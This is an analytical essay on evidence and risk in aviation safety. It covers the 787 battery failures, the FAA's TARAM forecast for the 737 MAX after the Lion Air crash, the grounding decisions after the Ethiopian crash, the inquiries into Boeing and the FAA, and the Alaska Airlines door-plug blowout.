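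Because all three failures happened in January, the JTSB would not rule out cold as a factor, though it admitted that three cases were too few to be sure. It also identified a risk that the enclosure does not remove. In tests, a venting cell often made the battery disconnect itself, so a 787 that had already lost its other power sources could lose its backup as well.

### The battery, the 787 or Boeing?

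In November 2014 the NTSB attributed the Boston fire to a short circuit inside one battery cell, whose failure spread to the others. It blamed Boeing for not requiring a design that could withstand the worst effects of such a short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing the omission. It also criticised GS Yuasa's manufacturing and the supervision of suppliers. Boeing had left Thales to audit GS Yuasa, and Thales missed the problems in cell production in both of its audits. The FAA had not audited GS Yuasa before the fire because it regarded the battery as a redundant system rather than a critical part.

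The two failures were strong evidence of a systemic fault in the battery. Both involved the same model of battery, but they happened at different airlines and in different parts of the aircraft, and one of the aircraft was almost new.

The battery failures are moderate evidence of problems elsewhere in the 787 programme. Boeing had given suppliers much of the work on the power system, and it did not keep track of how one of them made a safety-related part. It could have made the same mistake with other 787 components. But a joint FAA and Boeing team reported in March 2014 that the aircraft "was soundly designed" and met its intended level of safety. The team was judging its own organisations' work, so its finding is weaker evidence than an outside review would have been. Despite that favourable finding, the team recommended that Boeing make sure its suppliers understood their responsibilities.

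The two battery failures count as one piece of evidence about Boeing as a whole, because the same mistaken assumption lay behind both. Suppose, for illustration, that a company with a general weakness in its safety assessments is three times as likely to make such a mistake as a company without one. The mistake would then raise a 10% prior probability of that weakness to 25%. The second failure should not raise the probability again, although it was decisive evidence against the claimed failure rate.

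Even 25% may be too high, because the FAA made similar errors. When it wrote special safety conditions for the 787's batteries in 2007, it concentrated on overcharging and underestimated internal short circuits. The conditions were identical to those for the Airbus A380's emergency-light batteries, although the batteries differed in size and layout. The FAA might have approved a similar mistake by another manufacturer that used a large lithium-ion battery at the time.

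## The Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash

The FAA grounded the 787 before anyone knew why its batteries had failed. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the agency knew within days roughly what had gone wrong, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. FAA engineers also forecast how many more crashes the fault would cause. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed 132 days after the first, so their forecast can be compared with what happened.

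### Lion Air flight 610 and MCAS

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The 737 MAX had entered service only 17 months earlier. It had larger engines than older 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It relied on a single sensor, and on flight 610 that sensor gave a false reading. MCAS activated more than 20 times as the pilots tried to counter it, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The same fault had occurred on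 the aircraft's previous flight, when a different crew switched off the motor that moves the tail and landed safely.

Most 737 MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS. In 2016 Boeing had asked the FAA to let it leave the software out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA had agreed.

### The emergency directive

On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, warning that one bad sensor could cause repeated nose-down commands and possibly a crash. The FAA told pilots to use the existing procedure for a "runaway stabilizer", a horizontal tail that moves when it should not. The procedure ends with switching off the motor that moves the tail.

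Neither the directive nor the bulletin that Boeing had sent airlines the day before mentioned MCAS. The FAA had deleted the name from its draft. Stephen Dickson, who later became the agency's Administrator, explained that a name that was not in pilots' manuals might confuse a crew in an emergency. But Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that an MCAS failure looked quite different to pilots from an ordinary runaway, so they would be slow to recognise it, and that the FAA should have required training. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked for information.

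The FAA saw the directive as a stopgap and expected a permanent software fix by July 2019. It therefore had to judge whether the aircraft was safe enough to fly for about eight months with only the directive in place.

### How the FAA forecasts crashes

The FAA's tool for such judgements is the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). Before the agency introduced it in 2011, engineers relied mostly on their own judgement, according to the FAA's *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review by the main US scientific advisory body, gives the basic formula:

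risk = expected occurrences × probability that an occurrence leads to an unsafe outcome × severity

An analyst first chooses the fault to study, such as a failed sensor. The expected number of occurrences is the fault's rate per flight hour multiplied by the hours the affected aircraft will fly. For parts that wear out, the rate rises with age.

The analyst then estimates how likely the fault is to end in disaster, usually by multiplying several probabilities, such as the chance that the software reacts to a bad reading and the chance that the pilots fail to correct it. Service records are the best source for these probabilities. Without them, the analyst uses tests, certification data or expert opinion.

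Severity is the expected number of deaths in such an accident divided by the number of people on board. It can exceed 1 because the deaths may include people on the ground. To forecast deaths rather than accidents, the analyst multiplies the expected number of accidents by severity and by the number of people on board.

TARAM measures fleet risk and individual risk separately. Fleet risk is the expected number of fatal accidents, or of deaths, across all affected aircraft over a given period. Individual risk is the chance per flight hour that a person on board dies because of the fault. The 2011 handbook sets these levels for passenger airliners:

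| Measure | Period | Level that calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet risk, in accidents | Remaining life of the fleet, with no fix | Above 0.02 |
| Individual risk | The same | Above 1 in 10 million per flight hour |
| Fleet risk, in deaths | Next 90 days | None; used to rank faults by urgency |
| Fleet risk, in deaths | Until aircraft have the fix | Above 3 |
| Individual risk | Until aircraft have the fix | Above 1 in 1 million, urgent action may be necessary; above 1 in 100,000, the aircraft should not carry passengers |

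The 0.02 level is strict. A fault needs a mandatory fix if it has more than about a 1 in 50 chance of causing even one fatal accident before the last affected aircraft retires.

An invented example shows why the FAA needs both measures. Suppose 1,000 aircraft will each fly 60,000 more hours and a fault occurs once per million flight hours, or about 60 times in total. If 1 in 1,000 occurrences destroys an aircraft and kills everyone aboard, the fleet risk is 0.06, three times the limit. The individual risk is 1 in a billion per hour, a hundredth of its limit. In a fleet of a few old aircraft with a dangerous fault, the individual risk could be far too high even when the fleet risk is acceptable.

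TARAM has no risk level at which the FAA must ground an aircraft type. Only the Administrator can decide to ground one, and the National Academies thought this arrangement was right.

### The forecast of December 2018

FAA engineers completed a TARAM analysis of the 737 MAX on 3 December 2018, and a review board in Seattle considered it on 11 December. The engineers forecast that without a fix to MCAS, and even with the emergency directive in force, the fault would cause more than 15 fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over 30 years in a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The estimated fleet risk was about 750 times the level at which a fix becomes mandatory.

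The analysts assumed that only 1 crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS activated by mistake. They also assumed that a crash would kill everyone on board and 5 people on the ground for every 100 on board.

At a briefing on 14 February 2019, Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, and his colleagues told two leaders of the House committee that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off". That description is hard to reconcile with the TARAM analysis, which forecast 15 more crashes. Bahrami later told the committee's staff that he had not known the details of the analysis.

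Bahrami defended the decision to keep the aircraft flying, saying that pilots are part of the system and that regulators rely on them to do certain things. Dickson told Congress in December 2019 that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it made the forecast. But in written answers he said the agency had known that a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down, and had already decided to require a design change.

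### What the forecast implied for the next few months

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure read the forecast as one fatal crash every two years. That is a fair average over 30 years, but it overstates the immediate risk because most of the 4,800 aircraft had not been built yet.

The FAA's forecast was 15 crashes in a fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years, or 144,000 aircraft-years. That is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. Boeing delivered nearly 150 aircraft between the two crashes, which raised the fleet from about 240 to 387. An average of about 310 aircraft over those 132 days is 112 aircraft-years, so the forecast implied a 1.2% chance of another crash in that period. At that average fleet size, it implied one crash about every 31 years.

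The 90-day risk measure would also have been small. If deliveries were steady, about 290 aircraft were in service when the review board met. The forecast implies a 0.7% chance that one of them would crash in the next 90 days, or about 1.4 expected deaths. The second crash happened on the 89th day of that period.

The individual risk was also below its limit. If each aircraft flew ten hours a day, a person on board would have about a 3 in 100 million chance of being killed by the fault per flight hour. The limit is 10 in 100 million, and the average risk on US airliners from all causes is about 1 in 100 million. So on the FAA's figures, the agency had an overwhelming reason to make Boeing fix the fault, even though a passenger had little reason to avoid the 737 MAX.

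If deliveries had continued at the same pace until the fix due in mid-July, the forecast implies about 4.8 expected deaths by then, against a guideline of 3. The fleet would have reached 3 in early May. These rough figures spread the risk evenly over every aircraft-year, and the FAA may have calculated it differently. They still suggest that July was late, even if pilots were as reliable as the analysts assumed.

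### The assumption about pilots

The forecast is proportional to the chance that a crew fails. The table keeps everything else the same and changes only that figure.

| Share of crews that fail | Crashes over the life of the fleet | Chance of a crash in the 132 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's figure) | 15 | 1.2% |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 11% |
| 1 in 4 | 375 | 25% |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 44% |

The FAA could have checked its forecast against the Lion Air crash. If the fleet had grown steadily from zero to 240 aircraft over the 17 months before the crash, it would have flown 170 aircraft-years. The actual total was probably lower, because deliveries sped up. At the forecast rate, the chance of a crash in that much flying was at most about 1.8%. The forecast was therefore believable only if Lion Air had been very unlucky or the directive had made pilots far better at handling the fault.

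If a bad sensor led to a crash only when the crew failed to handle it, and crews failed 1 time in 100, the 15 forecast crashes imply 1,500 dangerous sensor faults, or one per 96 aircraft-years. At that rate, the analysts would have expected one or two faults by October 2018. There had been one, which lasted for two flights, so the implied fault rate fits the record well. If the crash forecast was too low, it most likely underestimated how often pilots would fail.

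Of the two crews who faced the fault before the directive, one recovered and one did not. Suppose someone had given a 90% probability to the FAA's failure rate of 1 in 100 and 10% to a rate of 1 in 4 (these priors are invented). One failure in two is 19 times as likely at the higher rate, so the probability of that rate rises to 68%. The chance of a second crash in the 132 days then becomes about 18% if the directive made no difference. The directive probably helped, because crews now knew what the fault could do and which switches to use, but it would have had to cut the failure rate enormously to justify 1 in 100.

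Boeing also had evidence from a 2012 simulator test, in which one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS and called the result "catastrophic". In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to react to a runaway stabilizer within four seconds. Boeing has found no record that it told the FAA about the test. The test involved only one pilot, but he was a professional, and his result would be surprising if pilots failed only 1 time in 100.

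Boeing had also judged that repeated MCAS activations would be no worse than a single one, and told the FAA so again in a presentation on 17 December 2018. The Lion Air pilots had corrected MCAS repeatedly before they lost control. The NTSB later found that Boeing had not accounted for the many simultaneous warnings that a faulty sensor triggers, which make the problem harder to diagnose.

### What the National Academies criticised

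The National Academies found TARAM's basic structure reasonable. Their main criticisms concern how the FAA handled uncertainty and who checked the results.

Officials compared a single best estimate, with no range around it, with the guideline. Analysts sometimes changed one input to see how much it mattered, but did not look at how several uncertain inputs might combine. The National Academies recommended collecting more data or relying more on other protections, such as backup systems, when the range crosses the guideline.

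A mandatory fix for the 737 MAX was necessary at every crew failure rate in the table above. Using a range of rates would have shown that the decision to keep flying depended much more on the rate. The individual risk is about 0.03 per million flight hours if 1 crew in 100 fails, 0.75 if 1 in 4 fails and 1.5 if half do. The last figure is above the level at which urgent action may be necessary.

There was also no documented independent review of the calculations or the decisions based on them. The National Academies contrasted this with the US nuclear regulator, which publishes yearly assessments of its own oversight and has had outside bodies examine it. An independent reviewer might well have asked where the 1 in 100 figure came from.

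The guidelines drew on accident data from 2002 to 2006, and the FAA had not updated the handbook in a decade. After the engineer who developed TARAM retired, the agency had one expert on it. The FAA had no written method for adding up the risks from several faults on the same aircraft type. The National Academies also considered it critical that the Administrator and senior staff know the results when a fault could have serious consequences. Bahrami's account suggests this did not happen in 2018.

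### What the FAA has changed

In October 2023, the FAA revised its rules for monitoring aircraft in service. *Monitor Safety/Analyze Data* (2023) adopts some of the National Academies' recommendations and requires staff to send TARAM results to Congress after certain fatal accidents. A later amendment covers uncertainty in risk calculations and changes who sits on the review boards.

A new handbook followed in draft. MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025), from a trade association of aircraft-parts makers, reported its release in March 2025. Three changes in the draft, the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, bear directly on the 737 MAX:

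- Analysts who rely on judgement should repeat the calculation with high and low values, particularly for human reliability.
- They should always compare their results with the historical record, if necessary by using the same inputs to "predict" accidents that have already happened.
- When the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic airline accident, the limit on expected deaths during the first response falls from 3 to 1.

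Even with the FAA's optimistic forecast, and on the same rough assumptions as before, the 737 MAX fleet would have reached the stricter limit of one expected death in early February 2019, about a month before the second crash.

The draft also warns analysts not to inflate risks to allow for uncertainty. This is sensible for an agency that has to rank many faults, since exaggerating one can draw staff away from another. But analysts still need to question optimistic figures, such as the 1 in 100, as closely as pessimistic ones.

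### How much should one crash change an estimate?

In *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues that people should estimate in advance how often disasters will happen, and change that estimate only slightly when one occurs, because the estimate usually already allowed for it.

His example is the possibility that Covid came from a laboratory. Suppose someone thinks the chance of a laboratory leak causing a pandemic in a given decade is equally likely to be 33% or 10%. Their overall estimate is about 21%. If they then learn that a leak caused Covid, the probability they assign to the 33% theory rises from 50% to about 76%, but their overall estimate rises only to 27.5%. Anyone who would ban dangerous research at 27.5% should probably ban it at 21% too, so in his view the answer about Covid should hardly affect policy.

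He adds that surprise leads to overreaction. In his account, the United States had failed to plan for an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001, and afterwards saw terrorists everywhere.

The argument works quite well for the Lion Air crash if one knows only that a 737 MAX crashed. If each 737 MAX made five flights a day, the type had made about 310,000 flights by October 2018. At the previous generation's rate of 0.08 fatal hull losses per million departures, the chance of a fatal crash in that time was about 2.5%. That is low, but with many new types and new airlines, a few are likely to have an early crash by chance. Someone who gave a 10% prior probability to a fault that tripled the rate should have raised that probability to about 24% after the crash. That would be a reason to investigate the aircraft, but hardly to ground it.

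Within nine days, however, the FAA knew that one bad sensor could make the software push the nose down repeatedly, and that every 737 MAX had the software. Alexander makes an exception for events like this, which reveal a deeper flaw in one's model of the world. The previous generation's safety record was a poor guide to an aircraft with a new system that could take control from its pilots. Alexander's approach would suit a crash caused by a flock of birds, which has little bearing on the next flight, but the Lion Air crash was good evidence of danger to any later flight with a bad sensor.

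A reader replied on Astral Codex Ten that many people have no estimate before a dramatic event and can reasonably change their minds a great deal after it. An organisation whose estimate is little more than a guess can reasonably do the same.

The table uses the gamma-Poisson formula, which combines earlier experience with new data, to show how much the result depends on the amount of experience behind a forecast. Every row starts from the FAA's forecast of one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years, but each assumes a different amount of experience behind it, measured in crashes. Each row then adds the second crash and the 112 aircraft-years before it.

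| Experience behind the forecast | New estimate compared with the old | Crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix |
|---|---|---|
| 10 crashes | 1.1 times | 16 |
| 1 crash | 2 times | 30 |
| A tenth of a crash | 10 times | about 150 |
| A hundredth of a crash | 47 times | about 700 |

Someone with the experience in the top row could reasonably treat the second crash as bad luck. Nobody can observe a hundredth of a crash, but the bottom rows use such fractions to represent an estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The FAA's forecast belonged in the bottom rows because, although its figure for sensor faults agreed with the record, nothing in the House committee's account indicates that the 1 in 100 was based on how crews had actually performed, and the little evidence that existed was against it.

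Alexander also makes an exception for events that happen twice in a row. He is writing about mass shootings by members of one group, but the same reasoning applies to crashes. A second crash so soon would have had a 1.2% chance if the forecast had been right, and a 25% chance if 1 crew in 4 failed. The second crash therefore multiplied the odds in favour of the higher failure rate by about 20, whatever they had been before.

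## The Boeing 737 MAX after the second crash

On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa for Nairobi, killing all 157 people on board. The aircraft was a nearly new 737 MAX, the second to crash in 132 days. Regulators had to decide whether to ground the type before anyone had read the flight recorders.

### Who grounded the aircraft, and why

China acted first, grounding 96 of the world's 387 MAX aircraft. Its regulator based the decision on similarities between the two crashes, according to DW's *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes* (2019). MPR News' *Growing number of Boeing Max 8 planes grounded after crash* (2019) reports that Indonesia grounded its 11 aircraft later that day. Singapore, Australia, Britain and several other countries followed on 12 March.

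| Date | Regulator | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | China | Both aircraft were newly delivered and crashed during take-off; zero tolerance for safety hazards |
| 11 March | Indonesia | Inspections to make sure the aircraft were airworthy |
| 12 March | European Union | Similarities to the Lion Air crash; two fatal accidents to a young type in under six months; no direct access to the investigation |
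| 13 March | Canada | New information |
| 13 March | United States | Satellite data and evidence from the crash site |

The European regulator grounded the aircraft, citing among its reasons a lack of access to the investigation. The FAA cited a lack of data as a reason not to ground it. On 11 March the FAA told other regulators that it had no data from which to draw conclusions. The next evening its acting Administrator, Dan Elwell, said that a review of the MAX's performance showed "no systemic performance issues".

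That review was weak evidence of safety. The FAA's forecast after the Lion Air crash implied one dangerous sensor fault per 96 aircraft-years, and US airlines had only 74 MAX aircraft, all less than two years old. They could easily have flown since 2017 without the fault occurring.

Some FAA engineers disagreed with the decision to wait. Wallace's *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers' 737 Max grounding recommendation* reports, from a 2023 review by the Transportation Department's inspector general, that staff at the Seattle office overseeing Boeing recommended grounding the MAX because the crashes looked alike. On 12 March one engineer drafted a risk analysis that put the danger at more than 13 times the FAA's guideline. An official noted that this implied a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days, according to Sawt Beirut International's *U.S. engineers recommended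 grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*. The inspector general found that the engineer never completed the analysis and that managers did not review it. The FAA, however, said it completed a risk analysis that day, according to Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*.

The evidence that changed the FAA's mind came from Aireon, whose satellites pick up the position reports that aircraft broadcast. Its data showed that the two flights had similar profiles, according to Quartz's *The global satellite network that convinced the FAA to ground Boeing’s 737*. On the morning of 13 March, Boeing staff called Ali Bahrami at the FAA and showed him the two flight paths laid over each other. They also told him that searchers had found part of the mechanism that moves the wing flaps, in the retracted position. MCAS works only when the flaps are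 retracted. Bahrami later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he went to Elwell's office and said they needed to ground the fleet. The FAA issued the order at 3 p.m.

A week later, the FAA (2019) explained to foreign regulators that new information had indicated "some similarities" between the accidents. China had given almost the same reason two days before the FAA acted, but when the FAA acted, it had measurements of the similarity.

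### What the count alone was worth

An observer who knew only that two aircraft of one new type had crashed could still have made a rough calculation. CBS News' *Air crash deaths globally fall by more than half in 2019* gives rates for large airliners of 0.30 fatal accidents per million flights in 2018 and 0.18 in 2019, so 0.2 is a reasonable normal rate. Airlines were making about 8,600 MAX flights a week, so a 25% chance of an accident in 60 days corresponds to about 4 per million, a useful comparison rate for a flawed aircraft.

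The number of flights the MAX had made is less certain. KING 5, a Seattle television station, estimated 650,000. Assuming five flights a day for each aircraft gives about 515,000, while an estimate based on the weekly schedule at the time of the grounding is only about 330,000.

| Flights before the grounding | Crashes expected at the normal rate | Chance of two or more | Likelihood ratio for a flawed type | Posterior from a 1% prior |
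|---|---|---|---|---|
| 330,000 | 0.07 | 0.2% | 114 | 54% |
| 500,000 | 0.10 | 0.5% | 60 | 38% |
| 650,000 | 0.13 | 0.8% | 34 | 25% |

For a given number of crashes, the likelihood ratio falls as the number of flights rises, because a type with 4 crashes per million flights should have had two or three crashes by 650,000 flights. If the fault only tripled the normal crash rate, the ratio would be about 7.

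Two crashes were therefore strong but not conclusive evidence. Observers also singled out the MAX because it had crashed. If 30 types had each made their first 650,000 flights at the normal crash rate, there would be about a 21% chance that at least one had two crashes.

### Why the flight paths mattered more

The FAA already knew of a fault that could crash the aircraft, so it did not have to rely on the number of crashes. It had to determine whether that fault or something else had brought down the Ethiopian flight. Before anyone looks at the details of a crash, the probability that a particular cause was responsible is that cause's share of all expected crashes.

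If the fleet had made 650,000 flights in all, it made about 260,000 of them between the two crashes. The expected number of crashes from ordinary causes in those flights was 0.052, and the FAA's December 2018 forecast implied another 0.012 from MCAS. So even on the FAA's optimistic figures, there was an 18% chance that MCAS had caused the second crash. If 1 crew in 4 failed to handle the fault, instead of the 1 in 100 that the FAA assumed, the chance was 85%.

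Of the two similarities China cited, the newness of both aircraft was almost no evidence of a shared fault, because airlines had been flying the MAX for less than two years and every one of them was new. The timing was more informative. The 2025 edition of Boeing's accident summary lists 28 fatal accidents from 2015 to 2024 besides the two MAX crashes, and 7 of them happened during take-off or climb. An unrelated crash would therefore match the Lion Air crash in this respect about a quarter of the time, whereas an MCAS crash nearly always would. The match makes the odds of an MCAS crash four times as high, which raises its probability from 18% to about 47%.

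Only one of those 28 accidents happened during the climb with the flaps retracted, and it killed one person. Airliners very rarely crash in this phase for ordinary reasons.

*Two Boeing 737 Max 8 Flights End in Tragedy* (Levin and Johnsson, 2019) had already reported on 12 March that both aircraft flew erratically and both crews asked to return. The satellite data made the comparison much more precise. When software repeatedly pushes the nose down and pilots pull it back up, the aircraft follows an uneven path that most other failures would not produce. Suppose, with invented figures, that an MCAS crash would produce a path this similar 9 times in 10, and an unrelated crash soon after take-off 1 time in 20. The match is then 18 times as likely if MCAS was the cause, which raises the probability of that cause from 47% to 94%.

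The flaps were retracted, as they must be for MCAS to operate. If they had been extended, the similar flight paths would have needed another explanation.

### Was the FAA right to wait?

The FAA had received preliminary flight data on 11 March, but its staff could not compare them properly with the more detailed record of the Lion Air flight. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* quotes the inspector general as saying that officials were also hearing that the aircraft's configuration suggested a cause other than MCAS. This presumably concerned the flaps, which would have been a good reason for doubt. The FAA described itself as "data-driven" in its testimony to Congress that May, *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019).

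A regulator that grounds aircraft because two crashes look alike may ground them too often. It may also have no clear test for when to let them fly again, because nobody knows what needs fixing.

The argument for grounding the aircraft at once is that a needless grounding does far less harm than another crash. The FAA's order applied only to US airlines and flights in US territory, and by 12 March other regulators had grounded much of the rest of the fleet. Based on the draft analysis, the 74 US aircraft had about a 1 in 500 chance of a crash in the two days between the FAA's notice of 11 March and its order.

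Suppose, for illustration, that a crash is 1,000 times as bad as grounding those aircraft for two days. Grounding them is then worthwhile if the chance of a crash is above 1 in 1,000. The FAA should have acted even if it gave the draft only an even chance of being right.

Waiting is easier to defend when the missing evidence will take months to arrive and a grounding would last as long. In this case, the FAA expected better data within days. If the data had ruled out MCAS, the FAA could have let the aircraft fly again almost immediately. In 2013, the FAA had grounded the 787 without knowing the cause of two battery failures that killed nobody.

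Grounding the MAX on 11 or 12 March therefore looks like the better decision, but the delay added little risk compared with the 132 days between the crashes, when the whole fleet flew with the fault.

The inspector general concluded that the FAA had followed its usual processes but that they were outdated. The review made seven recommendations, and the FAA agreed to all of them. One, listed by HSToday, was that the FAA document how it makes decisions such as grounding a fleet.

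### From one system to the whole company

The two crashes by themselves implicated only MCAS. Like the two 787 battery failures, they count as one piece of evidence about Boeing as a whole. Evidence about the company's management had to come from elsewhere, mainly from investigators who read its documents and interviewed its staff.

The largest of these investigations, by the House Transportation Committee, took 18 months. *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) groups the findings under five themes. Three concern Boeing's conduct: pressure to compete with Airbus' A320neo, faulty assumptions about the design and about pilots, and a "culture of concealment". The other two concern Boeing's relationship with the FAA, which authorises some Boeing employees to do certification work on the agency's behalf. The committee found several cases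 in which these employees did not alert the FAA to possible problems. FAA officials also described agency managers overruling the FAA's own experts at Boeing's request.

On 30 January 2019, after the Lion Air crash, Boeing wrote to the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual remained valid and that the differences MCAS made between the MAX and the previous 737 did not affect flight safety. It proposed the lightest form of training, in which pilots only read about the system. The FAA agreed to evaluate the proposal but doubted that the change qualified for such light training. It scheduled the simulator tests for 13 March, the day the MAX was grounded.

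The FAA also had problems. In February 2019 its staff drafted a review of how Boeing and the agency had handled MCAS during certification, and found no breach of the rules. A panel of regulators from several countries later found that the FAA had known something about MCAS, but that Boeing had given the information in fragments to separate groups, which made it hard for anyone to see what it meant.

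If MCAS complied with the rules, the rules were inadequate, and they apply to other manufacturers too. This makes the crashes somewhat weaker evidence against Boeing in particular. Compliance does not excuse Boeing for failing to pass on what it knew, such as the result of its 2012 simulator test.

### Did the House inquiry assume its conclusion?

Republicans on the committee did not endorse the Democratic staff's report. Sam Graves, the senior Republican, said the investigation "began by concluding that our system was broken and worked backwards from there", according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. He had earlier urged Congress to consider all the reviews of the crashes, according to AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*.

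The criticism is partly justified. The committee opened its inquiry within days of the second crash and obtained about 600,000 pages of records. Investigators would probably find worried engineers and managers preoccupied with deadlines in that many pages from any large manufacturer. Nobody has searched Airbus' records in the same way. The committee emphasized the countdown clocks that Boeing managers had put up in conference rooms, but these are weak evidence that the company was worse than its competitors.

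Some findings are stronger evidence of bad management than others. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators would find signs of schedule pressure at 9 in 10 badly managed manufacturers and 6 in 10 well-managed ones. Finding such signs would raise the odds of bad management by only half. Suppose also that 1 in 5 badly managed manufacturers would leave a "catastrophic" test result unreported, against 1 in 50 well-managed ones. Finding an unreported result would multiply the odds by ten.

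Investigators outside the House committee also found serious weaknesses. The Department of Transportation's inspector general stated its conclusion in the title of its report, *Weaknesses in FAA’s Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. The Senate Commerce Committee, then chaired by a Republican, found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure while the agency was reviewing the redesigned aircraft. It also found that senior FAA officials may have obstructed the inspector general's work. A later Senate Commerce Committee report, based on whistleblowers' accounts, described understaffed oversight offices and a continuing risk of undue pressure on people doing delegated work.

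These inquiries were not fully independent of the House's, since they all followed the same two crashes and shared some evidence. But their agreement makes it unlikely that the main findings came from one party's assumptions. Graves has a stronger case against the committee's broadest claim, that two crashes of a compliant aircraft proved the regulatory system "fundamentally flawed". One disastrous certification shows that the system can fail badly, but estimating how often it fails would require looking at the aircraft it certified without trouble.

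### The record since 2020

The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service on 18 November 2020, after Boeing redesigned MCAS. This time the agency checked the design changes itself instead of delegating the work to Boeing.

Airlines had not lost another MAX by the end of 2025, according to Boeing's newest summary. The type had made roughly 7.4 million departures by then, about 6.8 million of them after it returned to service. At the pre-grounding rate of roughly 3 crashes per million flights, those 6.8 million flights would have produced about 20 crashes. Even if the true early rate was only 1 per million, the chance of having no crashes would be about 0.1%. The changes to the software and pilot training almost certainly removed most of the danger.

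The record does not yet show that the MAX is as safe as the 737NG, which has had 0.08 fatal hull losses per million departures. With no crashes in 6.8 million flights, the 95% upper limit for the MAX is 0.44 per million. The MAX would need about 37 million flights in total without a fatal hull loss to bring that limit down to 0.08, which would take about 12 more years at the 2025 pace.

The MAX's lifetime rate of fatal hull losses will also take years to match its predecessor's. In 2019 KING 5 quoted a prediction that this might take a decade or more. The MAX would need about 25 million flights in total with no further fatal hull loss, which it would reach in about 2032 at the 2025 pace. Travellers have little reason to wait until then, because the lifetime rate includes two crashes caused by software that Boeing has since changed.

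Boeing's list for 2025 includes four accidents involving the MAX, none fatal. One aircraft hit swans, one hit an object over Utah, one stopped abruptly while taxiing in Phoenix, seriously injuring one person, and one was substantially damaged during a rejected take-off in Denver. Rates of fatal hull losses also leave out serious failures that kill nobody, such as the panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in January 2024.

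## The Alaska Airlines door plug and the inspections of Boeing's factories

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a mid exit door plug, fills an opening where MAX 9s with more seats have an emergency exit. The two seats nearest the hole were empty, and all 177 people on board survived, eight of them with minor injuries.

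The accident led to firmer findings of a systemic fault than most series of crashes do, because investigators went on to inspect the factory, where mistakes are common enough to count.

### How the plug lost its bolts

Four bolts stop the plug from sliding up and off the fittings that hold it against the cabin pressure. Investigators found that the bolts had been missing since before Boeing delivered the aircraft. The plug could creep upwards by a fraction of an inch on each flight, and on 5 January it came free. Pilots could not have noticed the movement on their routine walk around the aircraft.

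*In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the NTSB's report, traces the missing bolts to a small repair. Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier in Wichita, Kansas, that built the 737's fuselages, had sent this plane's fuselage to Boeing with five badly fitted rivets near the plug, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing's New Traveled Work Process Is Key To Its Rate Ramp-Up Plans*. Spirit kept workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, to correct such faults.

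| September 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6th | A Spirit contractor recorded that he had replaced the rivets; a Boeing inspector found that he had only painted over them. Spirit later said he had confused two aircraft |
| 8th to 11th | Spirit judged the damage acceptable; Boeing insisted on new rivets |
| 17th | Boeing staff noted that workers could not reach the rivets, and that anyone removing the plug had to write a removal record first |
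| 18th | Somebody opened the plug by 10:53 in the morning without writing the record |
| 19th | Somebody closed the plug between 17:09 and 18:39 without refitting the bolts |
| 20th | An inspector signed off the area after checking the paperwork for the rivets, without looking at the aircraft |

Boeing requires a removal record whenever workers disturb something that inspectors have already accepted. The record lists what they took off and calls for an inspection once they have put it back. Nobody created a record for the plug, so Boeing's system still showed it as installed and approved, and nobody was assigned to refit or check the bolts. By the 20th, workers had fitted the cabin wall over the plug.

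Nobody the NTSB interviewed said they knew who had opened the plug, and Boeing had kept its security video for only 30 days. Boeing's head of quality told reporters in June 2024 that the crew that prepares aircraft to leave the factory had closed it. At an NTSB hearing that August, she agreed that the interviews did not identify who had closed it.

Bad luck played a part. The most experienced member of the door team, who had worked on 737 doors for about 25 years, was on leave on both days. He believed he was the only person proficient with every type of door. The four other door workers the NTSB interviewed had less than two years' experience with 737 doors, and none had ever opened a plug. The team worked only the day shift, so none of them was on duty when somebody closed the plug.

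But if one man's holiday can have this effect, the factory itself has a weakness. Boeing had cut 737 production from about 52 aircraft a month to fewer than 10 after the MAX crashes and during the pandemic, and many experienced workers left. When it raised production again, it hired many people who had never worked in manufacturing. The head of the 737 programme estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from nearly 50% to 25% or 30% in a decade. Boeing's head of quality did not know of any assessment of the risks of that change.

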